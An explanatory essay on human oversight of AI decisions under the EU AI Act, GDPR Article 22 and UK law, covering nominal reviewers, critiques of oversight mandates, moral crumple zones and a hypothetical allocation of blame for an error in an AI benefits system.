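Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new dates still stood on 20 November 2026 and are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

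Those standards are meant to turn general duties into specific steps, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. Delays in writing them were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Providers therefore have more time but still little official detail on what effective oversight means.

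Systems in service before the relevant date fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A benefits agency that starts using a listed system in November 2027 might have almost three years before the duties apply to it.

### Drafting a report with a chatbot

An EU agency that commissioned a review like Deloitte's would probably have no duty under Article 14, because writing a policy review is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. The duty depends on the use, not on how much damage a mistake could do. A false figure in a national budget report might affect more people than a badly ranked job application, but only ranking applications is clearly a high-risk use.

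| Use of AI | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Correcting the language of a job advertisement | Not high-risk |
| Drafting a policy review or an aid evaluation | Not high-risk, but may need a label if published |
| Writing code for an online shop | Not high-risk |
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk |
| Grading students' exams | High-risk |

These answers are tentative because the classification guidelines are a draft and, even when final, will not bind the courts.

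A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves completed human work, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. In personnel work, it would typically cover formatting, organising information and finding duplicates, according to BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, because these tasks do not materially influence the decision about a person. Deloitte's false citations, which the firm said probably came from similar work, are a reason for caution here.

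Chatbots are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for every purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. An employer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's purpose, as might happen if a manager used a general chatbot to rank job applicants after its provider had clearly excluded recruitment.

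A published report may come under a different rule, Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's final guidelines on the article, the reviewer must at least check the facts, and "cursory editorial approval" does not count. The exemption also lapses if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. An organisation that approves a report and then has a chatbot shorten its summary of a court case might have to review it again.

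This is a better test of review than a signature, but a publisher can avoid it by labeling the text as AI-written. Readers then know that AI wrote the text, but no one has to check it.

### Decisions with a reviewer in name only

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

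The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "confirm" after every automated refusal and argue that a human had decided. The applicant would then lose the article's protections, although the outcome was the same.

European data protection authorities rejected this argument in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber. The company said its staff had taken part in decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but the court considered their role in several cases little more than symbolic.

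The EU's highest court went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

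The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into legislation. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

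The UK has also made more automated decisions lawful. Organisations can generally make significant decisions by computer if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter limits. UK organisations therefore have less need to pretend that a person decided, but pretending could still let them avoid providing these safeguards.

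The AI Act removes some of the incentive, because human involvement does not in itself stop a system from being high-risk. But the exception for preparatory tasks might restore it. Freshfields notes that the nature and degree of human involvement can support a claim that a system has only a limited role, so a provider might say its system only prepares decisions, even if reviewers almost always accept its output.

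A court needs more than the approval rate to tell whether a review was real. Better evidence would include how long each review took, whether the reviewer saw documents other than the system's summary, and how many planted errors the reviewer caught. The organisation holds most of this evidence, so a person who doubts that anyone considered their case may struggle to prove that no one did.

A brief cited by Spatola names Montana among the US states building stronger rules for public-sector AI. Montana's House Bill 178, passed in 2025, requires a human "in an appropriate responsible position" to review certain AI decisions and recommendations in state and local government. Such a position may give the reviewer authority, but it doesn't guarantee time or knowledge. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* makes the same objection to federal practice.

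### Whether oversight laws do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. He argued that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

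Green's second objection follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, so a government can adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject. The supplier can say its product only advises, and the agency can say an official makes the decision, so neither has to defend the system itself.

Later experiments, such as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, support his first claim for many kinds of review. But reviewers can catch an invented book or football match by looking it up, so the claim does not hold for every task. It is strongest for judgements that governments often want help with, such as whether someone is likely to commit another crime, where the reviewer has no record to check.

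Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. A benefits agency, for example, might test its reviewers on 1,000 old cases with planted errors, under the workload they would have in practice. If they caught only 15% of the errors, the agency could no longer cite their review as an adequate safeguard. It would have to improve the review, limit the system to simpler cases or abandon it.

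Such tests should be proportionate, because they take time and might deter agencies from adopting useful systems. They should also include a comparison with current practice, since officials working without AI make mistakes and may leave applicants waiting for months. Neither concern is a reason to assume that oversight works.

A different reply is that human decision-makers do more than catch errors. Ali Shah, who runs Accenture's responsible AI practice, said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast that having somebody accountable for what is done to us is central to the "social covenant" between people. If an official is named, the people affected by a decision know whom to question and where to start an appeal. Some people also think it is disrespectful to let a machine settle a serious matter that no human has considered, even if the machine is right.

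Appeals are valuable because applicants often know something the reviewer doesn't. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 25% of the errors corrects 125 and leaves 375. If one in five of those 375 people appeals, and the agency corrects 80% of the decisions appealed, another 60 people get the right result. That leaves 315 errors, 300 of them affecting people who did not appeal. They may not have known the decision was wrong or had the time to fight it.

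Appeals are therefore worth having even when they catch few of the errors, but they do not replace checking. An appeal does not require anyone to approve every decision beforehand. An official who reopens 75 contested cases and reads each file might give people more of a hearing than one who signs all 10,000. The argument from dignity also gives little support for having a nominal reviewer, because someone who clicks "approve" without reading the file has not considered the person's case.

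### Moral crumple zones

Even a reviewer with no real control can be useful to an organisation that wants somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the reviewer absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her 2019 article on the idea draws on accidents such as Air France flight 447, where attention centred on the pilots' mistakes more than on how automation had shaped the situation they faced. On the podcast, Laux cited two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the plane's nose down. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger in AI oversight, where a badly designed role can make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them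 the ability to prevent it.

Not everyone who takes the blame is a crumple zone, though. A reviewer who had an hour to check ten references and checked none had control and did not use it. Senior people can also face consequences. The partner responsible for the Deloitte review left the firm, and the investigation in Birmingham includes the former chief constable. Amazon called the outdated wiki incident a user error, which is closer to Elish's idea because the company also admitted that its own systems had let the mistake spread too far.

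### Causing, answering for and paying for an error

People arguing about blame often confuse three relationships a person can have to an error. A person **causes** an error if their action or omission contributed to it. They are **answerable** for it if others can require them to explain their conduct and correct the error. They are **liable** for it if the law can make them pay compensation or impose a penalty on them. Each can apply to a person without the others.

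Suppose that in 2031 a city agency in the EU uses a high-risk AI system to assess applications for help with rent. When an applicant photographs a payslip in two parts, the software counts it as two payslips and doubles the person's income. The supplier knows about the fault and mentions it in the instructions, but the agency never tests the system on photographs. The manager does not pass the warning on to the reviewers and expects each of them to handle 120 applications in an eight-hour day. A reviewer approves a refusal based on a doubled income, and the tenant falls into debt.

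| | Part in causing the error | Answerable for | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Sold software with a known fault | The design and the adequacy of its warning | Contract claims from the agency; a fine if it broke the AI Act |
| Agency | Used the system without adequate tests | The decision, to the tenant and the public | Payment of the missing support; perhaps compensation or a fine |
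| Manager | Withheld the warning and set the workload | Both choices, to the agency | Usually disciplinary action rather than damages |
| Reviewer | Approved the refusal | How they used the time they had | Usually none, unless they seriously neglected their duty |

The table simplifies the law, which differs between countries. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work, and each EU country decides how far its public authorities can face fines under the AI Act. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damage to property and loss of data. They would probably not help a tenant who lost only money.

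The reviewer had four minutes per application. If opening the payslips and adding up the income takes ten minutes, even a diligent reviewer could check only 48 of the 120. Blaming the reviewer for this refusal would make them a moral crumple zone. Disciplining them would not help the next tenant, because their successor would also have only four minutes per application.

Small changes to the story would alter that judgement. If the reviewer had been given 20 minutes, had known of the fault and had seen the same payslip twice, they would deserve much of the blame. If the screen had shown the calculated income but not the payslips, the supplier would have made the error almost impossible to catch and might have broken Article 14. If the supplier had concealed the fault, the manager could not have passed on a warning, but would still have to answer for the workload.

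The tenant should not have to work any of this out before getting help. The refusal letter should name an official who can see the payslips, restore the support and require the agency to look for other doubled incomes. That official probably should not be the reviewer who approved the refusal.
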